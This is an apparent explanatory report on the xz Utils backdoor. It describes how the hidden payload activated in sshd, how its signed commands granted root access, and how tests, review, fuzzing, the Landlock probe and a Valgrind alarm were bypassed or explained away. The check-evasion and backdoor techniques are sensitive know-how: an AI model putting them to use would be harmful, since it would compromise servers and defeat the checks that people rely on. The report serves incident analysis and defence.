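| Running | No tracing of the loader, and no debugger that it detected | Analysis sessions | Analysts following the code |

Freund thought the packaging condition was probably there to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. The other purposes in the last column are inferences from how the code works. The script treated a build as a Debian build if the source directory contained a file called debian/rules, so an investigator who knew about the condition could satisfy it with an empty file. One who didn't know would get a clean library from the suspect tarball and might conclude that the distribution had introduced the fault.

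The TERM setting describes a user's terminal. A system service normally starts without one, which is why Freund at first saw no slowdown when he started the server himself. He got the backdoor to run by clearing every setting except LANG, which selects a language.

Securelist gives the required path as /usr/bin/sshd, but this is probably a mistake. Martinet (2024) posted to the same thread a list of names that the object could recognise, which the reverse engineer Michael Karcher had decoded. The list has /usr/sbin/sshd, the path Freund had observed. It also has the TERM setting, two settings that indicate a graphical desktop, several that people use to trace or alter how programs load, and a long nonsense name with a nonsense value. According to Securelist, the backdoor switches itself off if it finds a setting with that name and value. Tan or an accomplice could have used this setting to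 protect chosen machines, but nobody has reported finding it on any machine.

### How liblzma got into the login server

SSH is the usual way to log in to a Linux machine over a network, and sshd is the server program that receives those logins. Most distributions take sshd from the OpenSSH project, whose own code doesn't use the compression library liblzma. Debian and several other distributions modify sshd so that it can notify systemd, the program that starts and supervises services, when it is ready. Przymus and Durieux explain that the modification uses sd_notify, a function from the library libsystemd, which depends on liblzma. The modified sshd loads liblzma because of this one-line status message. Arch Linux and Gentoo don't make this modification, and Securelist lists them as unaffected.

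A library shares the memory and privileges of the program that loads it, so code in liblzma could in principle interfere with anything in sshd. But sshd had no reason to call liblzma's compression functions, so the code needed another way to start running. Hans Jansen's patches from June 2023 provided one.

The patches introduced indirect functions (ifuncs), a feature of the GNU tools. An indirect function has several versions and a resolver, a small function that picks one of them when the program starts. The stated benefit for liblzma was a small gain in speed, because the resolver could choose a fast checksum routine on processors that supported it. Collin reworked the code and Tan merged it. The malicious build later used the missing underscore to change this resolver.

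Nobody has established whether Jansen's patches were part of the plan. Przymus and Durieux call the question unclear, noting that the patches took specific expertise and that the account went quiet soon afterwards. Collin found that the code needed some fixes, and has since removed indirect functions from the project. Indirect functions are a legitimate feature and the patches contained no malicious code, so they may have been an honest improvement that the attacker found useful.

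*The xz attack shell script* offers a different clue to when the work began. The scripts look for a file called crc_x86_clmul.h, which Collin gave that name on 11 January 2024. The analysis assumes that an earlier version looked for the old name and that Collin accidentally broke it by renaming the file. This is plausible, since few people could write and test all of this quickly, but the file name proves only that somebody edited the scripts in the six weeks before 23 February.

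### Why an early start mattered

A program calls functions in its libraries through a table of addresses, which the loader fills in. An attacker who could change an address in the table could make the program run their code instead of the intended function. Many programs, including sshd as distributions build it, therefore use a setting that makes the loader fill in the whole table at startup and then mark it read-only.

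The protection starts only when the loader locks the table. Resolvers run before then, because the loader needs their results to complete the table. The setting that protects sshd from later tampering therefore also let the backdoor run early. The build script added this setting to liblzma's own link options if it was missing, and stopped if it found an option that might delay the resolvers.

Freund found that the loader runs the resolver for the 32-bit checksum first. During that call, the malicious function only increases a counter and returns a normal answer. When the 64-bit resolver runs, the counter is 1 and the backdoor starts its main work. It checks the conditions described above, then searches the symbol tables, which list the functions each library offers. This slow search caused the login delay that Freund noticed.

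At this point the loader has not yet reached the table entry that the backdoor is meant to change, because it handles liblzma before sshd. The backdoor therefore uses the loader's audit feature, which normally notifies a developer's library each time the loader finds a function. It modifies the loader's memory to register its own hook, then waits for a notice about RSA_public_decrypt. When the notice arrives, the backdoor puts the address of its own code in the table and removes the hook. The loader soon locks the table with the false address in it.

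### The redirected login check

When a client tries to log in with RSA, a widely used method of signing and encrypting data, sshd calls RSA_public_decrypt to check the signature. It does so before the client has proved its identity, so anyone who can reach the server over the network can cause the call. An RSA public key consists of an exponent and a modulus, a number hundreds of digits long. The client sends the key, so it can put any data where the modulus should be.

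Securelist's *Hook analysis* explains how the attacker would have used this. The attacker sends a key whose modulus is really a packed message. The message begins with three numbers, and the backdoor works out

command type = third number + first number × second number

The result has to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. An ordinary key almost never produces one of these values, and for any other result sshd performs the normal check and the user logs in as usual. If the result is valid, the backdoor decrypts the rest of the message and verifies its Ed448 digital signature, which is made with a private key and checked with a matching public key. The object contains only the public key, so someone who took it apart could check signatures but not make them, and could not have used the backdoor to break in.

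The signed data also include a fingerprint of the server's public key. If an investigator recorded the attacker's message to one server and sent it to another, the fingerprint would not match and the second server would ignore the message.

Types 0 and 1 allow logins as root, the account with full control of the machine, and replace further functions in sshd so that it accepts a false key or any password. Type 2 runs a command contained in the message, and type 3 ends the session. The holder of the private key could therefore take over a server without an account on it. Afterwards the backdoor replaces the attacker's key with an empty one to keep incriminating data out of the log. It can also hide log entries or record a successful login as a failed attempt.

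Searching the object reveals little of this. According to Karcher, it contains no readable text because a single lookup table recognises all the names the backdoor needs and returns a number for each. The backdoor rebuilds the public key, still encrypted, from 456 ordinary machine instructions, each representing one bit. The result is 57 bytes, the length of an Ed448 public key.

### Details that remain unexplained

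Analysts have worked out how the backdoor starts and what it does, but not the reason for every detail. The build scripts modify both checksum resolvers when one would have been enough. *The xz attack shell script* suggests that Tan wanted the two to look alike in a debugger. The scripts also add compiler options that generally stop the tools from rearranging code, but their importance here is unclear. Many commands in the second script run the contents of variables that nothing sets. They could be leftovers from debugging or more places to attach updates.

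Coldwind noticed eight random-looking bytes in a comment in the first hidden script. They differ between the two versions, and he couldn't tell whether they meant anything. Part of the second script would produce an empty object file if a certain line appeared in gettext.m4, a neighbouring build file. The released tarballs don't contain that line, and the analyses describe this branch but don't explain its purpose.

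Parts of the running code are also unexplained. During the audit step it changes two values that together make the loader do nothing, and Freund wondered why it changed them at all. He also found that LANG had to be set, but Karcher's decoded list has no entry for it. Besides RSA_public_decrypt, the backdoor targets RSA_get0_key and EVP_PKEY_set1_RSA. Securelist reports that the OpenSSH version it examined, 9.7p1, doesn't contain EVP_PKEY_set1_RSA. The function does appear in ssh-keygen, OpenSSH's program for making keys, so the reference may have come from the attacker's own tool for preparing special keys. Alternatively, the code may have been meant for an older or unusual build of sshd.

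## Why each check passed the change or was explained away

Jia Tan committed the two planted test files on 23 February 2024, and Freund publicly warned about the backdoor on 29 March. Between those dates, the change went through nearly every check that a careful free-software project uses. Only Valgrind, the memory checker, reported errors, and Tan convinced the people investigating that the errors were false alarms.

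### The test suite

Freund and Collin seem to contradict each other about whether any tests used the planted files. Freund wrote that none did in version 5.6.0, but Collin points out in his notes at Tukaani that test_files.sh, the script that tests the decoder, picks its inputs by name pattern.

Collin is right about the mechanism, and running make check on 5.6.0 decompressed both files. Freund's remark is true in a narrower sense, because nobody had written a test specifically for these files and no other test needed them. Builds with CMake, an alternative to the Autotools, did not run test_files.sh until Collin added it in May 2024.

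In 5.6.1 Tan added a test that checks that xz can decompress bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz with the option --single-stream, which makes xz stop after the first stream. The first stream in this file is valid, so the test passes without reaching the corrupt middle stream that hid the script. Collin lists this commit among the backdoor commits. It was probably meant to explain why such an odd file was there.

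Passing the tests showed very little about the files, because the suite uses them to test the decoder and has no way to check the files themselves. The good- file decoded and the bad- file gave an error, as the older README *xz Test Files* requires. The byte swaps that hid the script also caused that error.

The rest of the suite tested compression, which still worked. Outside sshd, the tampered checksum code returned normal results, so a test of liblzma had nothing unusual to detect, even when the library contained the payload.

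Tan had already used tests as cover a month earlier. Przymus and Durieux date the first backdoor commit to 22 January 2024, when Tan added two sample files for a new filter that rearranges machine code for RISC-V processors so that it compresses better. *xz 5.6.1 "good" tests* (oogali, 2024) reproduces the commit log, in which Tan justified the files by saying that they achieved 100 percent code coverage of the filter, meaning that the tests now ran every line of it. Higher coverage is a normal reason to welcome a test file, but it measures only how much of the program the file exercises.

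Tan replaced the RISC-V files the next day, explaining that they now used a smaller dictionary, the stretch of recent data that the compressor refers back to. Collin had mentioned the dictionary size, and later wrote that this gave Tan a good excuse to update something in the backdoor code. Tan replaced the files again on 9 March, this time to catch "possible shifting bugs". oogali decompressed one with xz 5.6.1 and got something that was neither a Linux program nor text. The published accounts of the build scripts trace the whole payload to the other two files, so the purpose of the RISC-V files is unclear.

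### Code review

Collin reviewed Tan's code and often corrected it, but the test files were binary and had no source code for him to read. The README's excuse, that no better source code existed than the files themselves, was much older than Tan's involvement. *xz Test Files* contains a version of it that covers only .xz samples. A reviewer who demanded source code for a binary file would therefore have contradicted the project's own documentation. A reviewer could still have asked, since the ARM64 samples in the same directory came with a generator program. Collin has kept the test code for the RISC-V files in case somebody adds proper ones with a generator.

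People who reviewed commits could not see the altered build file because it was only in the tarball. As research!rsc notes, its presence there was not suspicious, since packing a release adds many legitimate .m4 files. To find the change, a reader of the tarball would have had to compare each .m4 file with the original from GNU or another project.

Collin did sometimes inspect Tan's tarballs, according to his notes. In 5.4.4, one of the archives was clearly too big because Tan had compressed it at the default level, and Tan replaced it. The change log in the same release gave the wrong identifiers for its two newest commits, because Tan had made them in one directory and copied them into another as patches. Collin could have asked Tan to rebuild the tarballs, but it "didn't feel worth it". In 5.4.5, Collin noticed that the file owners and permissions were wrong, so he compared that archive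 with one he had built himself.

All of these faults turned out to be harmless. A comparison like the one for 5.4.5 would probably have shown the altered lines of build-to-host.m4 in 5.6.0, perhaps among harmless differences between two versions of the GNU tools. His notes mention no visible fault in 5.6.0 that would have prompted such a comparison. After two years of small slips with innocent explanations, he also had reason to expect another.

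### Fuzzing

On 7 July 2023, two weeks after Hans Jansen's patches introduced indirect functions, Tan changed the project's OSS-Fuzz settings to disable indirect functions in fuzz builds. Tan's stated reason was that they are incompatible with the address sanitizer. research!rsc calls the change possibly innocuous, but also "more groundwork" for using indirect functions later.

The stated reason is believable, because a resolver can run before the support code that a sanitizer relies on is ready. Gentoo began to see crashes in 5.6.0 on 24 February 2024, the day of its release, and research!rsc attributes them to a real bug with indirect functions. Gentoo's developers sometimes build a program with extra counting code in each function to learn which parts run most. James (2024), in *app-arch/xz-utils*, recorded on 4 March that such builds of xz failed, and avoided the failure by leaving the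 counting code out of the two checksum resolvers. Tan then committed a fix, and Collin's notes confirm that the bug was real.

Tan's change to the settings probably didn't affect whether fuzzing would find this payload. OSS-Fuzz normally builds a project from its repository with the Clang compiler, while the backdoor needed the tarball, the GCC compiler and a Debian or RPM package build. A fuzz build would therefore not have contained the backdoor, with or without indirect functions.

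A sanitizer would also have been poor at detecting the payload. The compiler inserts a sanitizer's checks as it translates source code, and Tan's object file was already machine code, so it would have contained none. Valgrind could find the fault in 5.6.0 partly because it examines machine code, whoever compiled it.

Eight months before the attack, the change stopped the fuzzer from testing the mechanism the attack relied on. Tan had also been receiving the project's fuzzing reports since March 2023, so any report about a resolver would have gone to Tan. Both facts are consistent with a plan, but also with a maintainer who looked after the fuzzing and wanted to stop false alarms.

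### Signatures and component lists

Tan signed the backdoored tarballs, and the signatures were valid. A distribution can keep the maintainer's public key with its build instructions so that packagers can verify each new archive. Red Hat kept Tan's key, in a file called jia_tan_pubkey.txt, in the xz package sources for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10. That package contained xz 5.4.6, which is clean, but the same key would have verified 5.6.0. An engineer later flagged the leftover key as something to fix before release to avoid embarrassment.

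A signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a particular archive, which was true here. Signing the commits would have added just as little, since Collin found no indication that anyone had forged Tan's unsigned commits.

A software bill of materials lists a product's components and their versions. bentsukun.ch's *The XZ Backdoor* (2024) says one would not have prevented the attack, because the releases looked normal and came from the regular release manager. The list would have correctly included xz 5.6.0. It would have helped only after the discovery, when an administrator with thousands of machines had to find the affected ones.

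### The sandbox probe

Tan also sabotaged xz's Landlock sandbox, a protection unrelated to the login server. Landlock is a Linux kernel feature that lets a program give up some of its own rights, such as access to most files or to the network. The Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock* (2026) says that such a sandbox should limit the harm from bugs or malicious behaviour in ordinary programs. It suits xz, which often opens files from strangers. If a malformed file exploited a bug in the decoder, the sandbox would restrict what the attacker could do next.

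Older kernels lack Landlock, so the build has to find out whether it can use the feature. The original test only checked that a header file, linux/landlock.h, existed. Some systems have the header but not the system calls behind it, so on 26 February 2024, two days after the release of 5.6.0, Tan wrote a stricter test. This was a sensible improvement, and according to Collin's notes, he and Tan had discussed the need for it. The new test tries to compile a very short C program that mentions the necessary calls. The build includes the sandbox if the program compiles and leaves it out otherwise.

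In the CMake version, Tan's short program had a full stop alone on a line between the headers and the first function. This is a syntax error in C, so the program could never compile, and CMake always treated Landlock as unavailable. A user called sjw noted in the thread Freund had started that this failure is silent unless someone has explicitly required the sandbox.

Nobody would necessarily notice, because such tests often fail for good reasons. A Fedora build log in Red Hat Bugzilla's *Consider building with --disable-sandbox* shows what the tests look like in the Autotools version:

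| Sandbox feature the build looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| cap_rights_limit | no |
| pledge | no |
| Linux Landlock | yes |

The first two sandboxing methods belong to FreeBSD and OpenBSD, so "no" is the correct result on Linux. A third "no" would look like the other two and suggest an old kernel or old headers, and few people would read the log. The program also continues without a sandbox when the running kernel doesn't support one. Collin defends this as common practice, because xz would otherwise not run on such kernels.

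The full stop was hard to see even after the sabotage had become public. In *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, AlecTavi (2024) describes missing it while reading the change. AlecTavi then copied out the C program to test it, and it compiled, because AlecTavi had accidentally removed the full stop along with the plus signs that mark added lines in a diff. A reviewer who tested the code this way would have had good evidence for approving it.

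Collin (2024), in *CMake*, fixed the fault on 30 March by deleting one character. He called the fault sabotage and wrote of the broken test that "It never enabled it." The stray character could have been an accident, and the Autotools half of the same commit worked. But Tan was usually more careful, and one run of the new CMake test on a current Linux machine would have shown that it failed.

research!rsc places the error in the configure script, but the change that sjw posted is to CMakeLists.txt, and sjw couldn't reproduce the fault with the Autotools. Only 5.6.1 contained it, and sjw knew of no distribution that built xz with CMake. The practical effect was therefore close to nothing. The purpose is also unknown, because Landlock protects the xz command and the backdoor was in liblzma. research!rsc suspects preparation for something else, which is reasonable, but there is no trace of what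 that was.

### Valgrind and the false explanation

The payload in 5.6.0 had a bug that Valgrind could detect. On 27 February, Tan began emailing Richard Jones, who packages xz for Fedora, to get the new version into Fedora 40. Jones (2024) later told Fedora's developers that it was "supposed to be a safe change" that he had made at the xz author's request.

Early on 4 March, Scott (2024), in *Invalid writes regression in liblzma.so*, reported that about 130 of roughly 1,000 tests for PCP, a set of performance-monitoring tools, had started to fail over the weekend. He guessed these were all the tests that used Valgrind. The error was an 8-byte write in liblzma, 136 bytes below the stack pointer, which marks the end of the memory a running function has claimed. On x86-64 Linux a function may also use the 128 bytes below it, so this write fell just outside the permitted area.

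Jones ran Valgrind over some of xz's own tests and found no errors. He didn't say how he had built the copy he tested. If he compiled it by hand, he would have tested a clean library, because the hidden script added the payload only during package builds. That afternoon he reproduced the error with a program that did nothing but link to Fedora's liblzma. The payload's first steps ran in every program that loaded the library, although the rest ran only in sshd.

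His output listed _get_cpuid, the payload's one-underscore imitation of a standard function, among the calls that led to the error. The name of the backdoor's entry point was therefore in a public bug report 25 days before the warning. The clue is obvious now, but at the time it was one odd line in a trace that was otherwise mostly question marks.

By the evening Jones had a workaround, building xz with indirect functions switched off. The next day Scott confirmed that the PCP tests passed. The workaround should also have removed the backdoor, though nobody knew about it, because the hidden script did not add the payload to such builds. The repaired package then failed Fedora's automatic tests because of an unrelated problem. A Perl module in the stable release still required xz 5.4.6, so another developer arranged to rebuild the module. Jones left the bug report open because he had only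 worked around the fault.

On 8 March, Tan committed a patch that blamed the Valgrind error on the GCC compiler. According to the commit message, GCC sometimes left out instructions that manage the stack in the resolver, which made Valgrind falsely report an invalid write. The patch set GCC to keep them, and the message cited Scott's report as the bug it fixed. research!rsc calls the patch "a misdirection, but an effective one". Tan actually fixed the error by replacing the two test files that carried the payload. Mark Wielaard, a Valgrind developer who read the commits afterwards, estimated that the two changes were about an hour apart.

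Tan released both changes together in 5.6.1 on 9 March. A packager who upgraded saw the errors disappear, as Tan had predicted, and had no reason to doubt that the advertised patch was responsible. To test this, somebody would have had to build 5.6.0 with that patch alone. Jones named the patch as the fix that day. Two hours later, Fedora's development version had 5.6.1 and the report was closed.

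Tan's account fitted the project's history. Collin (2015) had silenced what he called harmless Valgrind errors in *liblzma*, after forgetting to run Valgrind before the 5.2.0 release. In another old commit to *liblzma*, the developer blamed GCC for reordering code so that Valgrind complained about a value that the program had not yet set. Neither case involved an invalid write, a more serious error, but a reader who remembered them would have found Tan's account familiar. The genuine resolver bug at Gentoo was also under discussion that week, so people already had a legitimate reason to distrust this part of the code.

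Wielaard found the false fix "somewhat plausible" even in hindsight and doubted that he would have become suspicious. He thought he should have been, because a fault of this kind had no real reason to appear only under Valgrind. But he knew that Valgrind can mishandle indirect functions, so a false alarm was a reasonable first guess. Eric Blake, another commenter on the report, wrote that Tan had used the bug to justify making the backdoor "even bigger".

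### Four kinds of failure

The checks failed in four ways, and some of them failed in more than one.

| Kind of failure | Where it happened | What let the change through |
|---|---|---|
| The check didn't cover the place | Review of commits; fuzzing | The altered build file was only in the tarball, and fuzz builds didn't contain the payload |
| The check covered it and passed it | Test suite; signatures; component lists | The files decoded or failed as required, and the maintainer's key and version number were genuine |
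| Somebody had weakened the check beforehand | Landlock probe; perhaps the fuzzing settings | A test that could never succeed looked like a missing feature |
| The check raised an alarm and people explained it away | Valgrind | A false cause arrived in the same release as the real repair |

Code review belongs in two rows because reviewers could see that Tan had added test files but couldn't read them, and they couldn't see the build file at all.

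The evidence for weakened checks is the thinnest. The Landlock sabotage came after the first backdoored release and affected a different program, and the fuzzing change may have been honest. Przymus and Durieux also find it suspicious that Tan tried early on to replace the project's test framework with Tan's own library, but well-meaning newcomers propose such changes too. The Landlock commit is still the clearest example of how to weaken a check. A stricter test looks like an improvement, and the damage shows up only if somebody checks whether the test can still succeed.

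The four kinds also require different things of an attacker. An attacker who knows how a check works can put a change in a place the check doesn't cover, or make the change satisfy the check, and XZ Utils publishes its tests. To weaken a check, the attacker needs permission to change it or a reviewer who accepts the change. To explain an alarm away, the attacker must be credible when somebody is asking questions. Tan was credible to Jones, who was dealing with the project's own maintainer and had no reason to treat the commit message as anything other than an expert's diagnosis.

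## From release to discovery in five weeks

The backdoor could reach servers only if distributions packaged the releases that contained it. Tan published 5.6.0 on 24 February 2024 and 5.6.1 on 9 March, and pressed packagers to adopt them. Most distributions move new software through stages. Debian puts a package into its unstable version first, then into testing, which eventually becomes the next stable release. Ubuntu copies many packages from Debian unstable. Fedora's development version, Rawhide, feeds its numbered releases, and Red Hat builds its commercial system, RHEL, from one of those releases.

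### The requests to adopt the new versions

Debian took 5.6.0 within two days and had it in testing by 5 March, according to the chronology at research!rsc. Ubuntu's development version got it through an automatic copy from Debian, as Nader (2024), an Ubuntu developer, noted on 29 February in *Please sync xz-utils 5.6.0-0.2 from Debian experimental*. He had an honest reason for requesting the update, since 5.6.0 decompressed files 60 percent faster on x86-64 processors in his tests.

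Tan lobbied Fedora directly. Jones (2024), who packaged xz there, described Tan as "very insistent" in emails about updating. Tan also praised the "great new features" of the 5.6 series, according to a remark copied beneath Freund's first Mastodon post about the backdoor (AndresFreundTec). Jones built 5.6.0 for Fedora 40 and the future Fedora 41. When the Valgrind errors appeared, he switched off indirect functions in both, which also kept the payload out. Fedora 41 later moved to 5.6.1 with indirect functions switched back on. Fedora 40 was in its beta freeze by then, so it stayed on 5.6.0 with them off.

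Tan's insistence was a weak warning sign. Another developer replied on the Fedora (2024) mailing list that he had urged packagers to adopt his own projects, and that packagers normally welcome a keen maintainer. If honest maintainers do this about as often as attackers, it is almost no help in telling which kind Tan was.

On 25 March Hans Jansen, who had contributed the indirect-function patches, reappeared and asked Debian (2024) to take 5.6.1, for which he had already prepared a package. The message promoting it said that the release "only fixes bugs" and would end a false Valgrind warning that could disturb other packages' tests. research!rsc notes that other addresses with no trace elsewhere on the internet joined in, as in 2022. Launchpad's *Change log for xz-utils package in Debian* records that the packager Sebastian Andrzej Siewior imported 5.6.1 on 27 March at 22:53 Central European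 Time.

At 12:45 UTC on 28 March, Tan (2024) sent *Sync xz-utils 5.6.1-1 (main) from Debian unstable (main)*, asking Ubuntu to copy the new package and giving the Valgrind fix as the main reason. Debian's security team withdrew 5.6.1 a little over two hours later.

### The systemd change

On 29 February a developer called teknoraver proposed a change to systemd that would have removed the backdoor's route into sshd. Distributions' modified sshd loaded liblzma only because libsystemd did. In a discussion that Kofler (2024) started on a Fedora list, a systemd developer explained that libsystemd needed compression libraries to read the system's log files, including old ones. The proposed change would have made libsystemd load each of these libraries only when something used it. A program that used libsystemd only to report that it was ready would then never have loaded liblzma.

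teknoraver's stated purpose was to shrink the small temporary system that Linux loads while starting up, a goal unrelated to security. The systemd maintainers merged the change on 5 March. The change makes it harder for other tools to identify which libraries a program depends on, as *Identifying dependencies used via dlopen()* (Alden, 2024) describes.

In the thread Freund had started, Solar Designer thought the systemd change might have made the attackers hurry. According to research!rsc, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont had the same idea. The dates only partly support it. Tan released 5.6.0 five days before the proposal, so the proposal itself can't have set that date, although two messages in late January had mentioned the plan. Tan released 5.6.1 four days after the merge, but needed to stop the Valgrind errors anyway. Jansen then waited until 25 March to write to Debian, which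 is slow for someone trying to get ahead of the systemd change.

The distributions' release schedules are a simpler explanation for the hurry. Fedora 40 was in beta, and Ubuntu 24.04, which would be supported for years, was due in April. Missing the Ubuntu release would have set the attacker back by much more than a few weeks. The systemd change probably wouldn't have protected either release in time, because it was still unreleased when the backdoor was discovered, as a commenter on LWN's *A backdoor in xz* (2024) pointed out.

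Lennart Poettering, a systemd developer, argued that the change would not have been enough, because libselinux, another widely used library, also loads liblzma and ends up in sshd. Solar Designer checked a few systems and found none where libselinux loaded liblzma. He added that the login modules Poettering expected to bring libselinux into sshd would have loaded too late for this payload. The payload had to act before the loader locked sshd's table of addresses. An attacker who needed that route could still have designed a different payload for it.

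### How Freund traced the delay to liblzma

Freund develops the PostgreSQL database at Microsoft. He was running small speed tests on a Debian unstable machine and wanted to reduce its background activity, which makes such measurements noisy. In the LWN discussion, andresfreund (2024) explained that he saw sshd processes using a surprising amount of processor time, even though the logins failed immediately because of wrong user names. He had not noticed slow logins.

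Such attempts are normal, since strangers and security scanners constantly try to log in to any machine reachable from the internet, as bentsukun.ch points out. Each attempt should take little processor time. But sshd starts a fresh copy of itself for every connection, so the payload repeated its slow search of the symbol tables each time, before the client had authenticated.

Freund ran perf, a Linux tool that samples what the processor is doing and attributes each sample to a function. It attributed much of the time to liblzma but couldn't name the function. Distributions often ship libraries without function names, so this alone proved little. Heavy work in a compression library during a failed login was much stranger. He then remembered an odd Valgrind warning from his automated PostgreSQL tests a few weeks earlier, after some package updates.

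He compared login times with a user name that didn't exist, so that every attempt would fail. He also ran sshd with a request for its help text, which doesn't need a server or a connection. Freund published these figures in his warning:

| What he ran | Condition | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Failed ssh login | Before the backdoored liblzma | 0.299 s |
| Failed ssh login | With the backdoored liblzma | 0.807 s |
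| sshd help text | Only LANG set | About 0.5 s |
| sshd help text | LANG and TERM set | About 0.01 s |

The login command used the same processor time in both cases, 0.202 seconds in its own code and 0.006 in the kernel, so it spent the additional half second waiting for the server.

When Freund first started sshd by hand, the delay disappeared, because the server inherited the TERM setting from his terminal, which kept the payload inactive. When he cleared the inherited settings and started sshd again by hand, the delay came back. Until then, someone might reasonably have blamed systemd, since the delay had appeared only when systemd started the server.

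The payload's defence against analysis let Freund turn the suspicious behaviour on and off by changing one setting. He recorded a run of each kind with Intel Processor Trace, which logs the branches a program takes, and looked for the point where the two diverged. He then used the debugger gdb to stop the program just before that point and examine what happened next. He wrote that he was neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer, and most of his findings came from watching the code run.

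Freund first thought that someone had compromised Debian's package. When he compared the tarball with the repository, he found that the malicious build line came from the xz project's own release. He told The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2024) that there was no single moment when he realised it was a backdoor.

### Two days of private work

Freund wrote to Debian's security team about the backdoor on Wednesday 27 March, according to Red Hat. The research!rsc timeline dates his private notice to 28 March, possibly because he told the wider mailing list where distributions share unpublished security problems that day. He did not report the backdoor to the xz project because one of its maintainers appeared to be involved.

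Debian passed the report to Red Hat. Red Hat staff searched VirusTotal, a large public collection of suspicious files, for the payload's fingerprint and found no match. Red Hat also brought in CISA, whose coordination system let companies outside the private list take part. In all, 48 organisations and teams joined the work.

Red Hat also had to decide whether to assign a CVE number, the industry's identifier for a particular security flaw, since the CVE system normally excludes malware. It assigned CVE-2024-3094 because the malicious code was part of a legitimate product and everyone needed a common name for it.

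Debian's withdrawal of 5.6.1 was publicly visible. Debian numbered the replacement 5.6.1+really5.4.5-1 because package managers normally upgrade only to a higher version number, and it wanted users to get the older code. The changelog recorded the return to 5.4.5 but gave no reason. On the morning of 29 March, Nader noted in the thread under Tan's request that Debian had gone back and said he would look deeper. Freund published his warning almost seven hours later.

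That Friday was Good Friday, and Freund apologised for the timing in a follow-up. He also thanked the people who had helped improve his text, and blamed nervousness and a single cup of coffee for not crediting them earlier.

### Luck and method

Freund told LWN's readers that the discovery "Really required a lot of coincidences". The Star's *Why a near-miss cyberattack put US officials and the tech industry on edge* (2024) put the words "we lucked out" above its account of his find. In the same article, Arasaratnam, who heads the Open Source Security Foundation, stressed how sophisticated the attack was. Docker's *OpenSSH and XZ/liblzma* found it "hard to overstate how lucky we were", since no tool would have detected the backdoor.

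There is a lot of evidence that luck helped Freund find the backdoor. He was using a test version of Debian in the few weeks when it contained the payload. He was measuring small differences in speed, and strangers happened to be trying to log in while he watched. The payload's symbol search took half a second, when a better-written one might have taken a few milliseconds. Roccia (2024), whose slides on the attack have a page headed "A Bunch of Coincidences", also points to a compiler option. Freund had chosen to use -fno-omit-frame-pointer everywhere, which makes each function keep a fixed reference point on the stack. This may have caused the Valgrind errors he later remembered, which came from a stack layout that the payload didn't expect.

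Others give more credit to his habits. Bryan Cantrill and Adam Leventhal, hosts of the podcast Oxide and Friends, argued that his habit of digging into details "saved us all". Arasaratnam wrote that open source allowed people to find, report and deal with the backdoor quickly, according to TechTarget's *XZ backdoor discovery reveals Linux supply chain attack*. The LWN article on which AlecTavi commented calls the luck massive but adds that chance favours a prepared community, in which curious people can take a misbehaving system apart.

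Part of the disagreement is about whose chances people mean. Suppose N people run test versions of Linux and each has a probability p of spotting the payload and tracing it within a month. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If 1,000 such people each have a 1 in 500 chance of finding the backdoor, the chance that at least one of them does is about 86 percent. The person who succeeds would still look back on an unlikely chain of events. If each has a 1 in 50,000 chance, the total falls to about 2 percent, and a discovery is luck. Nobody knows how many such people there are or what chance each has.

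The earlier Valgrind reports suggest that people noticed something odd fairly often but rarely followed it up. Scott and Jones both saw the errors in early March, and both accepted the project's explanation. Open code didn't prevent this, and it helped Freund mainly after he became suspicious, when he could read the scripts, compare the tarball with the repository and post everything for others to check.

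Somebody would probably have found the backdoor eventually, because a half-second login delay on many servers would have annoyed more people. But administrators often put up with slow logins, and Tan could have fixed the delay in another release, as happened with the Valgrind errors. The discovery was lucky mainly because it came a few weeks before Ubuntu 24.04 and Fedora 40 were due. By that summer, the holder of the private key would have been able to enter production servers.

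### Which systems had the backdoored versions

Nearly all the affected systems were test or fast-moving versions that few companies run on their servers. The dates for openSUSE, Kali and Arch are from TechTarget.

| System | Backdoored release it carried | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Debian unstable and testing | 5.6.0 from 26 February and 5 March; 5.6.1 reached unstable on 27 March | Affected |
| Fedora 41 (Rawhide) | 5.6.0, then 5.6.1 | Affected, except while indirect functions were off |
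| Fedora 40 beta | 5.6.0 | Early builds only |
| openSUSE Tumbleweed and MicroOS | 7 to 28 March | Affected |
| Kali Linux | 26 to 28 March | Affected |
| Ubuntu 24.04, in development | 5.6.0 | Development version only |
| Arch Linux | Images from 24 February to 28 March | sshd doesn't load liblzma |
| RHEL, SUSE Linux Enterprise, openSUSE Leap, Amazon Linux; stable Debian, Fedora and Ubuntu | None | Unaffected |

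Tumbleweed is the closest to a system for everyday use, since it has no separate stable releases and its users receive new versions continually.

Red Hat counts Fedora 40's nightly beta builds as affected, whereas Jones wrote that Fedora 40 was lucky. Both fit Jones's account, because the first builds of 5.6.0 came before he switched off indirect functions on 4 March. Debian's advisory, which Daniel Richard G. (2024) quoted in the Ubuntu thread, was also broad. It covers every version since 5.5.1alpha, which Debian had uploaded on 1 February, three weeks before Tan committed the two files with the payload. Debian was probably being cautious.

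Commercial systems would have been exposed next. pbonzini (2024), in *How the XZ backdoor works*, expected RHEL 10 to inherit xz 5.6.1 from Fedora 40. Fedora 40 had 5.6.0 without the payload, but a later update to 5.6.1 could have restored it.

No one has reported an attacker using the backdoor. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) notes that nobody has seen any code uploaded through it, so what the attacker planned to run is unknown. The lack of reports is only moderately reassuring, because the payload could hide log entries and only the holder of the private key can test whether a server responds. Better evidence that little happened is that the backdoor was exposed only briefly and mostly on test machines.

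### The clean-up

Downgrading xz removed the payload but couldn't undo anything an intruder might have done while it was active, so CISA told users both to downgrade and to look for malicious activity. Red Hat reinstalled all its own machines that had run the affected Fedora versions.

Distributions also worried about their build machines, which had been running the suspect library while compiling thousands of other packages. Debian stopped its builds on 30 March to reinstall those machines from the stable release. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, postponed the beta of 24.04 by a week and rebuilt every binary package in it, because it couldn't yet rule out that the backdoor had altered other packages. Arch had switched on 28 March to building xz from Git instead of the tarball.

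GitHub blocked the xz repository and suspended the accounts of both Tan and Collin. According to the LWN article, this only hindered people trying to analyse the attack. GitHub restored Collin's account on 2 April and the repository a week later. Collin removed the malicious files that day and released a clean version, 5.6.2, on 29 May.

In August 2025 the security company Binarly found that at least 35 images on Docker Hub still contained the backdoor. Docker Hub is a public library of images, which are packaged file systems used to start containers (programs that run in isolation from the rest of a machine). Debian declined to remove its own images among the 35, explaining that they were old development builds of historical interest and that people should use newer images instead.

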